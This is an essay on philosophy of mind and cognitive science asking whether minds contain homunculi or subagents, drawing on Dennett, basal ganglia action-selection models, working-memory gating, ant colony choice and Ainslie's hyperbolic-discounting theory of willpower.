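Nizami thinks that the inner agents cannot become simpler. By his definition, a homunculus contains an endless series of others, each as capable as the first. Dennett's simplified agents would then not be homunculi, but this does not weaken Dennett's argument. In *Multiple drafts*, a critic of Dennett's later views finds the strategy fair enough but would rather call the simple agents "black boxes".

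Nizami also objects that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, as nested agents would have to. But agents can be nested in an organisation without being physically inside each other. An army's platoons are parts of companies, although the soldiers only stand next to each other on the parade ground. Nizami rejects this comparison because each homunculus in the endless series depends on instructions from all those inside it. That is true of the endless series, but Attneave and Dennett were proposing to replace that series.

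His better objection is that even the stupidest agents do something that people do, since picking a number or saying yes or no is making a decision. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who wrote in 1980 that nobody knew how to reduce the intentional (roughly, states that have a purpose or are about something) to the non-intentional. In the mountain program, the switches replace the decision, because a circuit can close without anyone deciding. But 10101000001 stands for the height of Ben Nevis only because a programmer filled in the table and a user reads the answer. John Searle, whom Nizami also quotes, concluded that without a homunculus there is no computation, "just an electronic circuit".

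A brain has no user who reads its signals. When a diner runs from a predator, for example, signals in the brain cause the legs to move. Philosophers still dispute whether such causes and effects are enough to make a signal *about* a predator. The dispute matters more for explaining understanding than for explaining choice, because the signals move the legs whichever side is right.

Language models have made Margolis's doubt harder to sustain. They answer questions that users ask in their own words, in ordinary English, and they run on hardware that only does arithmetic. Dennett wrote that if a program works, we can be certain that its theory contains no undischarged homunculi. Yet no programmer drew a flow chart for these models. Training determined what their components do, and researchers can so far describe only some of it. So unintelligent components can produce this ability even when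 nobody can list the smaller tasks that make it up. Someone who agrees with Margolis can still deny that the models understand what they are asked.

Nizami himself proposes that abilities such as comparing and deciding emerge from the activity of vast numbers of neurons. Temperature emerges from the motion of molecules, and physicists explain it by that motion, which is the kind of explanation Dennett wanted. But Nizami suggests that true emergence may be incomprehensible. If so, his proposal doesn't explain these abilities any better than a theory with a homunculus does.

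### Words for whole persons

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker (2003) objected to using words such as "see", "remember" and "decide" for parts of a person or animal. In their view, these words apply only to the whole person or animal, so saying that a neuron decides is meaningless rather than false. They called this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Dennett replied that scientists who use such words for parts mean only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the abilities. His earlier view was closer to that of his critics. Sober notes that in *Brainstorms* Dennett called it a category mistake to apply "want" or "believe" to anything below the level of the person.

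Figdor objects that Dennett's reply would let no discovery count against homuncular functionalism, because whenever scientists report memory in a neural circuit, a defender of the theory can say that it isn't real memory. The reply is fair only if the theorist specifies what the reduced ability includes. Suppose a part of the woman quasi-wants to browse, meaning only that boredom strengthens her urge to open a news site. We can't infer that the part will look for a way around a site blocker, though we could infer this about a person who wanted to browse.

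### Neurons that compete

Thirty years after *Brainstorms*, Dennett still believed that a machine could replace a neuron, but he regretted suggesting that the inner agents form an orderly bureaucracy. In a computer, every circuit gets the power it needs however well it performs. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did, and that the winners are those that use dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals to gain influence in the brain's networks. He concluded that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early".

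Dennett's description of neurons in a life-or-death struggle fits a developing brain better than an adult one. Large numbers of neurons die while the nervous system is developing, and survival often depends on getting enough growth-promoting chemicals from the cells they connect to. A commenter on *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc* suggests that these early deaths might favour neurons whose activity helps them survive, but doubts that neurons vary enough for this to happen. Most neurons that survive development then live for decades.

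Dennett's revision does not restart the regress. A neuron can take up nutrients and strengthen its connections without any view of the wider world, and Dennett remarked that if neurons are conscious, "then so is athlete's foot". They would be agents in the weak sense at most. But a component in a flow chart does its task because a designer gave it that task, while a theorist who says that a neuron pursues its own supplies must also explain why this leads it to do anything useful for the animal. Dennett offered only the outline of a chemical "economy" that harnesses the competition. Selfish neurons also don't make a browsing subagent more likely, because they would compete for energy in the same way in the brain of someone who wrote all morning.

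### Agency by degrees

Dennett later extended the idea to the rest of the body with the biologist Michael Levin. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) urge biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". They argue this partly on practical grounds. They expect researchers who try to micromanage cells like bricks to fail at growing organs for transplant, because cells have their own ways of deciding where to go and what to stick to (*Time to treat cells as agents with agendas*, 2020). But they also compare cells to "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents.

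Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) reprints passages in which Levin and Dennett place all systems on a continuum, according to the size of the goals they can pursue. They reject the view that humans have real goals and everything else only seems to. A single cell keeps its own chemistry steady. Cells that join in networks can pursue larger goals, such as building an organ, and brains can pursue larger ones still.

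Levin's best-known evidence comes from flatworms. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) describe an electrical pattern in the worm's tissues that determines how many heads it will grow after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern, and it need not match the number of heads the worm has now. Chis-Ciure and Levin see the pattern as a representation of something that does not yet exist, which they think answers critics who say that cells lack real representations. But a thermostat's dial also represents a temperature that the room has not reached, so the finding supports agency in the weak sense more clearly than in the strong one.

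Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a measure of intelligence: the logarithm, to base 10, of the resources a random search would need divided by those the organism's own search needs. A score of 3 means that the organism is a thousand times more efficient than chance. For an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head in a barium solution, their estimates range from about two hundred to 10²¹ times more efficient than chance, or scores from 2.3 to 21. Measuring efficiency is better than arguing about the word "cognition". However, the ratio alone doesn't measure the ability to reach the same end by another route when something blocks the first, which Chis-Ciure and Levin, following William James, also associate with intelligence. A marble in a bowl lacks this ability, yet it reaches the bottom far more efficiently than it would by wandering at random.

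The graded view stops the regress only if agency eventually reaches zero, and shrinking at each level does not guarantee that. *Notes on Compositional Agency* puts Levin's position as a formula in which a system with an agency score of *x* consists of parts that score *x* − *ε*, where *ε* is fairly small. Suppose that a person scores 100. If each level down loses at least 5 points, the score reaches zero within twenty levels and the regress stops. But if the losses keep halving, from 25 to 12.5 to 6.25, the score never falls below 50, and the parts at every level are still substantial agents.

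Bodies also have a limited number of levels. There are six steps from a person down through organs, tissues, cells, the structures inside cells and molecules to atoms. At 5 points a step, an atom would score 70. Unless the theorist can name many more levels or is willing to call atoms agents, the score must drop sharply at some steps. The theorist can use the scores to find those steps, but still has to explain how parts with little agency produce a whole with much more, as the arrangement of switches explained how a machine can compare two heights.

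In a theory of subagents in the strong sense, the parts one level below the person are planners nearly as capable as the person. Levin's evidence about cells doesn't support this, because cells are several levels further down and far less capable by any plausible measure. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Richard Ngo would count a part as a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world, which would presumably exclude cells. Someone could accept everything Levin and Dennett say about cells and still think that a person has only one planner.

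## How can coherent choices come from components that are not agents?

A coherent person does not start two incompatible actions at once, can keep a goal in mind while attending to something else, and concentrates harder when there is a distraction. Neuroscientists have built computer models of all three abilities in which no component makes plans or has information about the whole situation, even though each ability seems to require someone in charge.

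### Releasing one action at a time

An animal cannot approach food and run from a predator at the same time, because both actions use its legs. The basal ganglia, the brain structures that Sotala describes as receiving bids for actions, seem to keep it from trying to do both. In 2001 Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published an influential model of how the basal ganglia do this, now called the GPR model after their initials. Humphries and Gurney (2021) write in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* that later researchers built directly on the model's advances, which is rare for a computer model of a brain circuit.

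The basal ganglia select an action by ceasing to block it. A blog post on *Cognitive Control* describes the steps. Neurons in the premotor cortex fire in a pattern that represents a planned movement, but too weakly to start it, because the basal ganglia are inhibiting the loop between the premotor cortex and the thalamus. The striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, receives the plan and information about the context, and can remove this inhibition. When it does, the plan's activity builds up and the movement begins. Because a plan can be active while it is still inhibited, an animal can consider an action without carrying it out.

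The GPR model has a separate channel for each action. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, which extends it, each channel receives a number called its salience. Salience represents the commitment to that action and depends on what the animal perceives in its surroundings and in its own body. A channel's salience reduces the inhibition on its action. The subthalamic nucleus excites all the output channels, which increases the inhibition on every action. The model performs the least inhibited action.

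A much simplified version shows how the two effects work together. The inhibition on an action starts at 0.5, rises by half the total salience of all actions, and falls by 1.5 times the action's own salience. Suppose that for the woman at her desk, browsing has a salience of 0.6 and fetching coffee 0.2, while writing starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 as the deadline gets closer.

| Action | Inhibition when writing is at 0.4 | Inhibition when writing is at 0.8 |
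|---|---|---|
| Browse | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Write | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fetch coffee | 0.8 | 1.0 |

She browses at first and later writes, although the salience of browsing has not changed. Nothing in the browsing channel responds to the switch by raising that salience or by accepting ten minutes of browsing at lunchtime as a compromise.

The circuit also steadies behaviour, because a loop through the thalamus and cortex adds to the salience of the action under way. If the loop adds 0.1 to browsing, the salience of writing has to rise above 0.7 for writing to take over, so she will not switch back and forth whenever one salience briefly exceeds the other.

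The model explains how a brain that already has saliences can act on one of them without an inner judge to compare them. However, *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model* assumes that areas of the cortex compute the saliences. The model therefore does not explain how a brain works out that a report due at noon matters more right now than a news story, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by deciding.

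Actions may also compete outside the basal ganglia. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* criticises most models for neglecting the cortex's role in making decisions, and has the options compete in both the cortex and the basal ganglia. It also disputes the view that damage to the basal ganglia always devastates voluntary movement. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of mice making simple visual choices. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Some of it may result from the choice without contributing to it, but the recordings make it hard to believe that the brain decides in a single place. They aren't evidence for subagents either, since a competition can take place in many areas without a planner in any of them.

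### A gate that learns what to remember

People often act on instructions they heard minutes ago, so their choices cannot depend only on what they perceive now. Psychologists call the store that holds such information *working memory*, and some theories include a "central executive" that manages it. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2007), in *Towards an executive without a homunculus*, review attempts to replace this executive with a mechanism. They described their own model in detail a year earlier in *Banishing the Homunculus*.

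One explanation uses a laboratory task called 1-2-AX. A participant watches a stream of digits and letters and presses a button after each one. The right-hand button is correct for an X straight after an A if the last digit was a 1, and for a Y straight after a B if the last digit was a 2. The left-hand button is correct for everything else. The participant has to remember the last digit while the letters change, and ignore irrelevant symbols such as C.

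Working memory therefore has to take in new information quickly and protect old information. The model does both with a gate, which uses the same kind of circuit that releases movements. Here the loop runs to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When "Go" neurons in the striatum fire, the gate opens and the prefrontal cortex stores the current symbol. "NoGo" neurons act to keep the gate closed. The prefrontal cortex contains many small groups of neurons, called stripes, each with its own gate, so the model can replace the letter without losing the digit.

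| Symbol | What the gates do | Contents of memory | Correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One stripe stores it | 1 | Left |
| C | All stay closed | 1 | Left |
| A | Another stripe stores it | 1, A | Left |
| X | All stay closed | 1, A | Right |

If the digit had been a 2, the same A and X would have called for the left-hand button.

Something has to open the right gate at the right time. Hazy and colleagues accept that the model needs an intelligent homunculus to operate the gates unless the designer builds in the knowledge of when to open each one or the model learns it. Their model learns it from rewards. Early in training, it may store the 1 by chance, still have it in memory when the A and the X appear, press the right-hand button and receive a reward. The reward causes a burst of simulated dopamine, which strengthens the connections to the Go neurons, while a result that is worse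 than expected causes a dip that strengthens the connections to the NoGo neurons.

The reward may come many symbols after the gate opened, so the model also needs a way to credit that opening. Dopamine neurons in animals suggest one. If a tone regularly comes before a reward, these neurons at first fire at the reward and later fire at the tone. In the model, the dopamine burst likewise moves from the reward to the stimulus that was worth remembering. It then arrives just as the gate opens for the 1, and makes the gate more likely to open for a 1 in future.

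The model learned the 1-2-AX task by trial and error alone. A larger version also learned a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and the Stroop task, in which people see colour words and name the colour of the ink. Like people, it was slower to name the ink when the word named a different colour. In related work with a simpler gate, researchers trained networks on each task with only a fraction of the possible stimuli, such as 30 per cent. Only networks with an intact prefrontal cortex and gate could apply the tasks to the remaining stimuli to any significant degree.

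The designers supplied the stripes, the circuit and the learning rules. In the larger version they also supplied an input specifying the task, and gave every object its own consistent pattern of activity, so the network did not have to learn to recognise a triangle. None of this puts an intelligent agent inside the network, but another input, which could signal explicitly whether to store, ignore or recall something, does part of the job the gate was supposed to learn. The claim that the model needs no built-in knowledge of its tasks is therefore more convincing for the trial-and-error learning of 1-2-AX than for the larger version.

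Experiments with drugs give some reason to think that real brains have such a gate. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine. In a learning task, patients on medication learned more from choices that turned out well, and patients off it learned more from choices that turned out badly, as the model predicted. In a second experiment, more relevant to working memory, healthy volunteers took a low dose of haloperidol, which the researchers believed would increase bursts of dopamine. The volunteers became better at updating their memory with relevant letters, but had trouble ignoring those letters when they became distractors. This fits a gate trained by reward, which should be slow to change, better than an executive who could stop storing the letters once it understood the new instructions. The result doesn't rule out an executive that struggles against old habits, but the model also accounts for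 which letters caused the trouble.

### Does the reward smuggle in the goal?

In the 1-2-AX task, an experimenter decides to reward pressing the right-hand button after 1, A and X, so a skeptic can object that the goal was in the reward all along. *Making working memory work* divides the same model's learning mechanisms into a "critic" and an "actor". The critic learns which contents of memory are relevant to the task and trains the actor, which operates the gate. The critic learns relevance only from what tends to lead to reward, although it may sound like a homunculus with good judgement. If the experimenter had rewarded an X after 1 and B instead, the same network could have learned that rule.

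The objection is correct about where the goal comes from, but a reward contains very little information. It indicates only that things went well, so the network has to learn which symbol to store, when to store it and in which stripe. The model therefore explains how a system can learn to pursue a goal, but not why it has that goal.

Evolution can explain why food and warmth are rewards. Animals whose brains treated sugar as a reward tended to survive, and no part of the brain had to understand nutrition. Writing a report is harder to explain, because nobody gives the woman a sip of juice after each good paragraph. One explanation is that finished paragraphs have become associated with praise or pay, as the tone became associated with a reward. This is better than positing an inner reader that recognises good paragraphs and issues a reward, because that reader would be able to judge writing,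 and the numbered argument would apply to it.

Learned associations don't explain how people take up a new goal as soon as someone describes it. Hazy and colleagues regard this as a serious gap. Monkeys need months of training to learn one laboratory task, while human adults usually need a few sentences and some practice. They propose that people spend their childhood learning basic operations, such as matching and comparing, and combine them when they hear instructions. In 2006 this was still a research plan, and their model needed extensive training.

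### Measuring conflict

The woman can remember that she should be writing and still be giving in to the news site. A coherent system has to increase its effort at such moments, which seems to require someone to watch for them. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, 2001) proposed that the brain could instead measure how much it is preparing incompatible responses at once.

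In their models, each possible response has a unit with a level of activity, and rival units inhibit each other. The amount of conflict is

conflict = the sum over all pairs of *w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activities of the two units in a pair and *w* is the strength of the inhibition between them. With *w* equal to 1 and each pair counted once, activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09. Activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, nearly three times as much.

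In this formula, conflict depends on how strongly the responses are active as well as how evenly matched they are. Two responses at 0.1 each are perfectly matched, but their conflict is only 0.01. Responses at 0.9 and 0.5 are less evenly matched but have a conflict of 0.45. This seems right for a warning signal, since two weak impulses do not need much control.

In the Stroop task, the word "red" printed in green ink activates two conflicting responses, "red" and "green". Botvinick and colleagues applied a measure of this kind of conflict to existing models of tasks that engage the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, to test whether it could account for activity there. In a second study, they fed the measure back into the system that controls attention and simulated several features of people's behaviour.

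In a simple example of such feedback, attention to the ink on each trial equals half its previous value plus the conflict on the previous trial. If attention starts at 0.2, an easy trial with a conflict of 0.09 leaves it almost unchanged at 0.19, while a hard trial with a conflict of 0.25 raises it to 0.35. The ink is then more likely to determine the response the next time it disagrees with the word. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* uses a similar loop for a task in which people respond to a central letter and ignore those around it. Its monitoring unit is connected to one unit that directs attention to the centre and another that directs it to the surroundings.

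The conflict is the same if the two responses swap levels of activity, so the measure cannot show which should win. In the Stroop task, the instruction to name the ink determines which response should win. For the woman, the conflict would be just as high if it were her day off and thoughts of work kept interrupting her reading. To help her finish the report, the signal has to strengthen a goal already in her working memory. Conflict monitoring therefore depends on something like the learned gate and cannot replace it.

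The evidence from the brain is also weaker than the arithmetic. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* notes that researchers still dispute whether the anterior cingulate detects conflict or something else, such as the likelihood of an error or time spent on the task. They also do not know exactly how the signal changes information processing. If the region tracks something else, Botvinick's model would still show that an unintelligent component could trigger more control, but there would be much less reason to think that brains contain such a component.

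### Homunculi named after tasks

By about 2000, many psychologists agreed that a single inner controller explains what people control but not how. They divided the controller into functions such as "shifting" between tasks, "updating" working memory and "inhibition" of unsuitable actions. One slogan of the time was "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) argues that this division produced many homunculi instead of getting rid of them, because researchers confuse a task with a mechanism. For example, saying that a driver stopped at a red light because of good inhibition only restates that the driver stopped.

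The confusion can also distort measurements. In the stop-signal task, people respond to a stimulus as fast as they can, but on some trials a second signal, such as a tone, tells them not to. Researchers estimate how long stopping takes and have usually treated the result as a measure of inhibition. Suppose two people both need 150 milliseconds to cancel a response after detecting the tone, but one detects it in 50 milliseconds and the other in 100. Their stopping times will be 200 and 250 milliseconds, so the second person will seem to have poorer inhibition, even though they differ only in how quickly they detect the tone. Verbruggen and colleagues had found in their own experiments that successful stopping depends partly on detecting the signal.

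Verbruggen and colleagues propose to explain control through the simpler processes of detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. In their example, a person sees crisps and a carrot. Evidence for each possible action builds up in a separate total, and the person eats the carrot if the total for eating it reaches its threshold first, so no component has to resist the crisps. This does not explain why the evidence for eating the carrot builds up faster in someone on a diet. They answer that preparation, learning and rules held in memory all affect these processes. We also need an account of how a rule gets into memory and stays there, which the gate is meant to provide.

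The criticism applies to only some parts of the three models. In the GPR model, "inhibition" means that some neurons reduce the firing of others, which physiologists can observe. In the model of Hazy and colleagues, "updating" means that a gate opens, and the model includes a specific mechanism for opening it. The saliences and the task instructions are more open to the criticism, because the models include what these inputs do but not how a brain would produce them.

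### Inconsistent ants, consistent colonies

A group can be less coherent than its members, as in the preference cycle among three consistent subagents, but ant colonies show that it can also be more coherent. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, studied *Temnothorax* ants, which choose a nest site as a group when they move. They gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same difficult choice between two sites, then tested whether adding an unattractive third site as a decoy changed that choice. The decoy should have made no difference.

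A decoy can show that a chooser has no fixed value for each option. Suppose 100 ants divide evenly between nests A and B. An experimenter then adds a decoy nest that resembles A but is slightly worse, and now 65 ants choose A, 30 choose B and 5 choose the decoy. A has gained 15 ants, although neither A nor B has changed. This cannot happen if each ant gives every nest a fixed value and picks the best.

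Isolated ants made the mistake of switching their preference between the same two nests depending on the decoy they had encountered. Colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. Sasaki and Pratt point out that random errors cancelling out don't fully explain this. If the decoy biases every ant in the same direction, averaging their choices will preserve the error.

The colony may avoid the error because its members do not have to compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model that reproduces colony behaviour. An ant that finds a site either accepts it and recruits nest-mates to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. Suppose that ants accept A on 40 per cent of visits, B on 20 per cent and the decoy on 2 per cent. If they visit A and B equally often, A gains recruiters twice as fast as B whether or not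 the decoy is there. An isolated ant, however, may visit all three sites and compare them, and the decoy distorts that comparison.

Groups do not always make better decisions than individuals. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) also reports that individual ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. Recruitment can also make a group's choices inconsistent, because recruits bring in more recruits and a small early lead can grow. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows in a mathematical model that the best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback suits two options may therefore change its preference when a third appears. A group's coherence depends on how its members interact as well as on how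 many there are.

An ant that can find its way home has some claim to be an agent, even in the strong sense, but the model of the colony's choice uses very little of this ability. In the model, each ant only has to accept or reject one site at a time, and the ants reach a decision without trading concessions or predicting what other ants will do. Similarly, a person's consistent preferences are not evidence that the person contains a consistent chooser, or several agents that have reached an agreement.

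### A termite colony or a ship

Dennett compared the mind to an insect colony. He and Nicholas Humphrey wrote that termites build mounds and raid other colonies without a master plan, each going about its own business, and that a person similarly has no central controller. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that there is no little man in the brain but rejects the comparison with termites.

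Her alternative is a ship that steers by a map. The crew take instrument readings, and a computer uses them to mark the ship's position on the map, compares routes to the destination and gives an order, such as to head north. The crew can be automatons who carry out orders without understanding where the ship is. Information from all over the ship comes together on the map and affects what the whole ship does next. In a termite colony, by contrast, information goes straight from each termite's senses to its movements.

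This difference affects behaviour. Suppose a colleague tells the woman that her deadline has moved from noon to three. She can immediately put off a phone call, plan a proper lunch and stop worrying about the next half-hour. If each of these activities depended on a separate learned response to its own cue, the news would change none of them until she had learned new responses. Ismael argues that a system with a map of itself and its surroundings can adjust to a new situation even when the stimulus in front of it is the same. The mechanisms for releasing actions and measuring conflict do not provide such a map, so they cannot account for all of a person's coherence.

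Ismael's proposal does not bring back the homunculus, because comparing routes on a map is a calculation that we can divide into simple steps, as Dennett's programmer would. But the ship's computer has a destination, a map and a way of choosing a course, and if it can find another route when one is blocked, it is an agent in the strong sense. This is awkward for anyone who holds that a person contains no inner agents. It does less to support a theory of subagents, because the ship has only one computer, which has no other agent to bargain with.

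### Does talk of subagents do any work?

Jan Kulveit has called for a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, in which agents are made up of other agents. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that this is a very poor model of a single human mind. The critic said that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, who have known about it since Minsky, and that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. Kulveit thinks a human mind can reasonably be modelled as composite. He added that the larger agent need not be more powerful than its members. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency of its own, but not very much.

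The critic did not say what would count as useful work, but one test is whether calling a component an agent lets us correctly predict something we otherwise could not. Calling the browsing channel in the GPR model an agent fails this test, because the channel has a salience and an effect on the other channels, and neither could produce a plan for getting around a site blocker. Much the same is true of a stripe's gate and the unit that measures conflict.

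For these three mechanisms, this supports the critic better than an appeal to what neuroscientists believe. It doesn't settle the question for the whole mind, because people sometimes plan ways around their own precautions, and none of the three mechanisms explains how. A single planner like the one on Ismael's ship could do this if her urge to browse temporarily set the destination. Kulveit also wanted the theory to specify how an agent's values should develop over time, and a theory could be useful for that without describing how a brain selects actions. It would explain more about the human mind than its rivals do if it could account for behaviour that requires at least two planners, each adjusting to what the other is likely to do.

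## Do people bargain with their future selves?

A smoker who turns down a cigarette because of what she might do tomorrow seems to be treating her later self as a second planner. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases his bargaining theory of willpower on such cases. The parties to the bargain are one person at successive moments, so the theory doesn't need agents that exist at the same time. The earlier and later selves disagree because a reward is worth more to the person the sooner she can have it.

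### How a preference reverses

Ainslie starts from the way rewards lose value with delay. In experiments on people and several other species, the value of a reward falls roughly according to the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay and k measures the chooser's impatience. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose the woman who should be writing has a k of 1 per day. An evening of browsing is worth 30 to her immediately, and an evening of writing brings praise worth 100 three days later.

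| When she considers the choice | Value of browsing | Value of writing |
|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 3.75 | 9.09 |
| As the evening begins | 30 | 25 |

A week ahead, she plans to write, but when the evening comes she browses. With these numbers, her preference changes about seven hours before the evening begins. She has learned nothing new about either activity, but the passing week has multiplied the value of browsing by eight and the value of the praise by less than three.

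Someone who discounts exponentially, as standard economic theory assumes people do, would not change her mind. If each day of delay removed 40 per cent of a reward's remaining value, the praise would be worth 21.6 as the evening began, and browsing would be worth 30. A week earlier, both values would be smaller by the same factor, so she would prefer browsing then too.

When researchers fit curves to individual adults' choices about money, an exponential curve fits about half of the adults better than a hyperbolic one. Ainslie presumes that these people began as hyperbolic discounters and learned to compensate. Children discount hyperbolically, which gives him some support, but his presumption also allows him to count possible counterexamples as people who are good at bargaining.

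Suppose the choice comes up every week and the woman decides for two weeks at once. Browsing on both evenings is worth 30 + 3.75 = 33.75 to her, and writing on both is worth 25 + 9.09 = 34.09, so she writes. Browsing is still worth 5 more on the first evening, but writing is worth 5.34 more on the second. An exponential discounter who preferred browsing on one evening would prefer it for any number of evenings.

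Ainslie uses "resolve" for an intention that draws its strength from a series of choices in this way. He distinguishes it from suppression, in which a person keeps a temptation out of mind without weighing it. Suppression can keep someone from stopping to scratch an itch while crossing a puddle, but Ainslie doubts it can keep anyone on a diet, because sooner or later the dieter will ask whether the diet is worth the effort.

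### The case for one exception

The woman cannot really choose for both weeks at once, because next week she will be free to choose again. As this week's evening begins, she values the four possible plans as follows:

| This week | Next week | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| Browse | Write | 39.09 |
| Write | Write | 34.09 |
| Browse | Browse | 33.75 |
| Write | Browse | 28.75 |

Her best plan is to browse tonight and write next week. But next week she will again prefer to browse that night and write the week after, so if she always follows her best plan she will never write.

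These values have the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. Ainslie likens a person's recurring choices to a repeated version of the game, in which a player may cooperate now to avoid losing the other's cooperation later.

The comparison is inexact because next week's self cannot punish this week's self for an evening that is already over. She can only look back and conclude that she is someone who browses. Ainslie calls what holds the bargain together *recursive self-prediction*. A person treats her present choice as a test case, so how she chooses now affects what she expects of herself later.

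We can calculate how strongly she must believe this. Suppose she expects to write on each later evening with probability *p* if she writes tonight, and with probability *q* if she browses. She loses 5 by writing tonight. If there is one later evening, she expects to gain (*p* − *q*) × 5.34 in return, so *p* must exceed *q* by about 94 percentage points, which few people could believe of themselves. If there are four later evenings, the expected gain is (*p* − *q*) × 13.62, and a difference of about 37 points is enough. Resolve should therefore be easier to sustain against a temptation that will recur many times.

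Ainslie's colleague John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to show that precedent matters. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her, since refusing won't change that. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she still has no reason to refuse, since one more cigarette would do no harm. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future is undecided and her choice now affects it.

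If a lapse changes what people expect of themselves, and that expectation changes what they do next, the lapse is a cause of their later behaviour as well as a symptom of their character. A sceptic could object that a choice may be evidence about the future without affecting it, since browsing tonight might reveal a lazy streak that writing tonight would not cure. But clinicians have described how drinkers, dieters and smokers who relapse after abstaining often lose confidence in their ability to resist. Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso (1977) found that craving followed the belief that one had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself.

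People can also change the terms of the bargain. A smoker may allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and she can't invent extra ones. If she instead made an exception for hard days, she would soon be smoking on most days. People can also give up in one area to protect the others. A student who loses her nerve when about to speak in class may decide that she just can't talk in class, so that further failures there don't weaken her courage elsewhere.

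This flexibility makes the theory lifelike but hard to test. Ainslie accepts that nobody could deduce a person's choice from the rewards on offer alone, because the choice also depends on what precedent they think it sets.

### Is a self at a moment an agent?

The woman at eight o'clock on Monday evening is an agent even in the strong sense, since she may find a way around a site blocker that she installed on Sunday. But she uses the same memory and the same skill with computers on both days. We can describe this as two planners who take turns with one brain or as one planner whose goals change, and nothing she does on either day tells us which description to prefer. (How far choices alone can reveal the number of agents behind them is a more general question.)

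The homunculus problem poses little difficulty for Ainslie. A Monday self has all the abilities of the whole person, so it could not explain those abilities, but Ainslie does not use it to explain them. He uses the discount formula to explain why she prefers browsing, and the succession of selves to explain why her preferences conflict. He also compares competing "interests" within a person to interests in a legislature, but an interest in his sense need only be a tendency to seek a certain reward.

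It is less clear that successive selves can make an agreement. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to watch television during a coffee break. Before the break, they prefer one episode to none, and none to two. After one episode, they prefer two to one. If they foresee this change and expect to give in to it, they will watch nothing, even though at every moment they prefer one episode to none. Both selves would seem to gain from a deal in which the later one stops after a single episode.

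*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that no such deal is possible, because the selves would have to be united enough to share a resolution but separate enough for one to owe the other something. If the two selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything, because it did not exist when the earlier one made the resolution. It is like a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest in the hope of getting help in return. Helping the neighbour might be kind, but the farmer made no promise. If the selves are stages of a single person, that person has changed their mind, and there is no point in keeping a promise to someone who no longer wants it kept.

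This is a good argument against the idea that people keep resolutions because they owe it to their earlier selves, but Ainslie's account doesn't rely on such a debt. His smoker refuses the cigarette because smoking it would make her expect less restraint from herself tomorrow. The argument also concerns whether resisting temptation is rational, whereas Ainslie wants to know what makes people resist. Still, it shows that his "bargain" is not much like an exchange, since today's self comes to expect restraint that no later self has promised.

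Ainslie's selves come close to internal bargaining because they have different preferences and each acts partly on a prediction of what later selves will do. But for parts of a mind to bargain, they would have to exist at the same time and affect one another. Monday's self can respond only to what she expects Tuesday's self to do, not to what Tuesday's self actually does, and a single planner could form the same expectation.

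The philosopher Gold treats both the person at a moment and the person over time as possible agents. In her example, she would like to eat just one biscuit with her coffee, but after each biscuit she wants another, and she regrets it when the packet is empty. If she identifies with the person who will live through the whole afternoon, she can ask what that person should do and stop at one, much as a footballer passes the ball because the team is more likely to score that way. On this account, willpower is a change in which agent does the choosing. This leaves unexplained why someone would take the longer view with the packet still open, which Ainslie explains by what she has at stake.

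### Keeping to a plan

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2005) analyzes willpower without positing successive selves. He imagines someone who likes wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. A second glass would ruin the evening's work, so this person adopts a policy of drinking only one. During dinner, however, they briefly value having a second glass, just this once, more highly than stopping at one. Bratman asks whether it can be rational to stick to the policy at that point, and gives two arguments that it can.

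Bratman holds that we are agents who persist over time, and that when a person's attitudes conflict, an attitude has more authority to speak for the person the more it organises their thinking and action over time. By this standard, the one-glass policy has more authority than the wish for a second glass, because it organises every dinner and the work that follows it rather than only the next few minutes.

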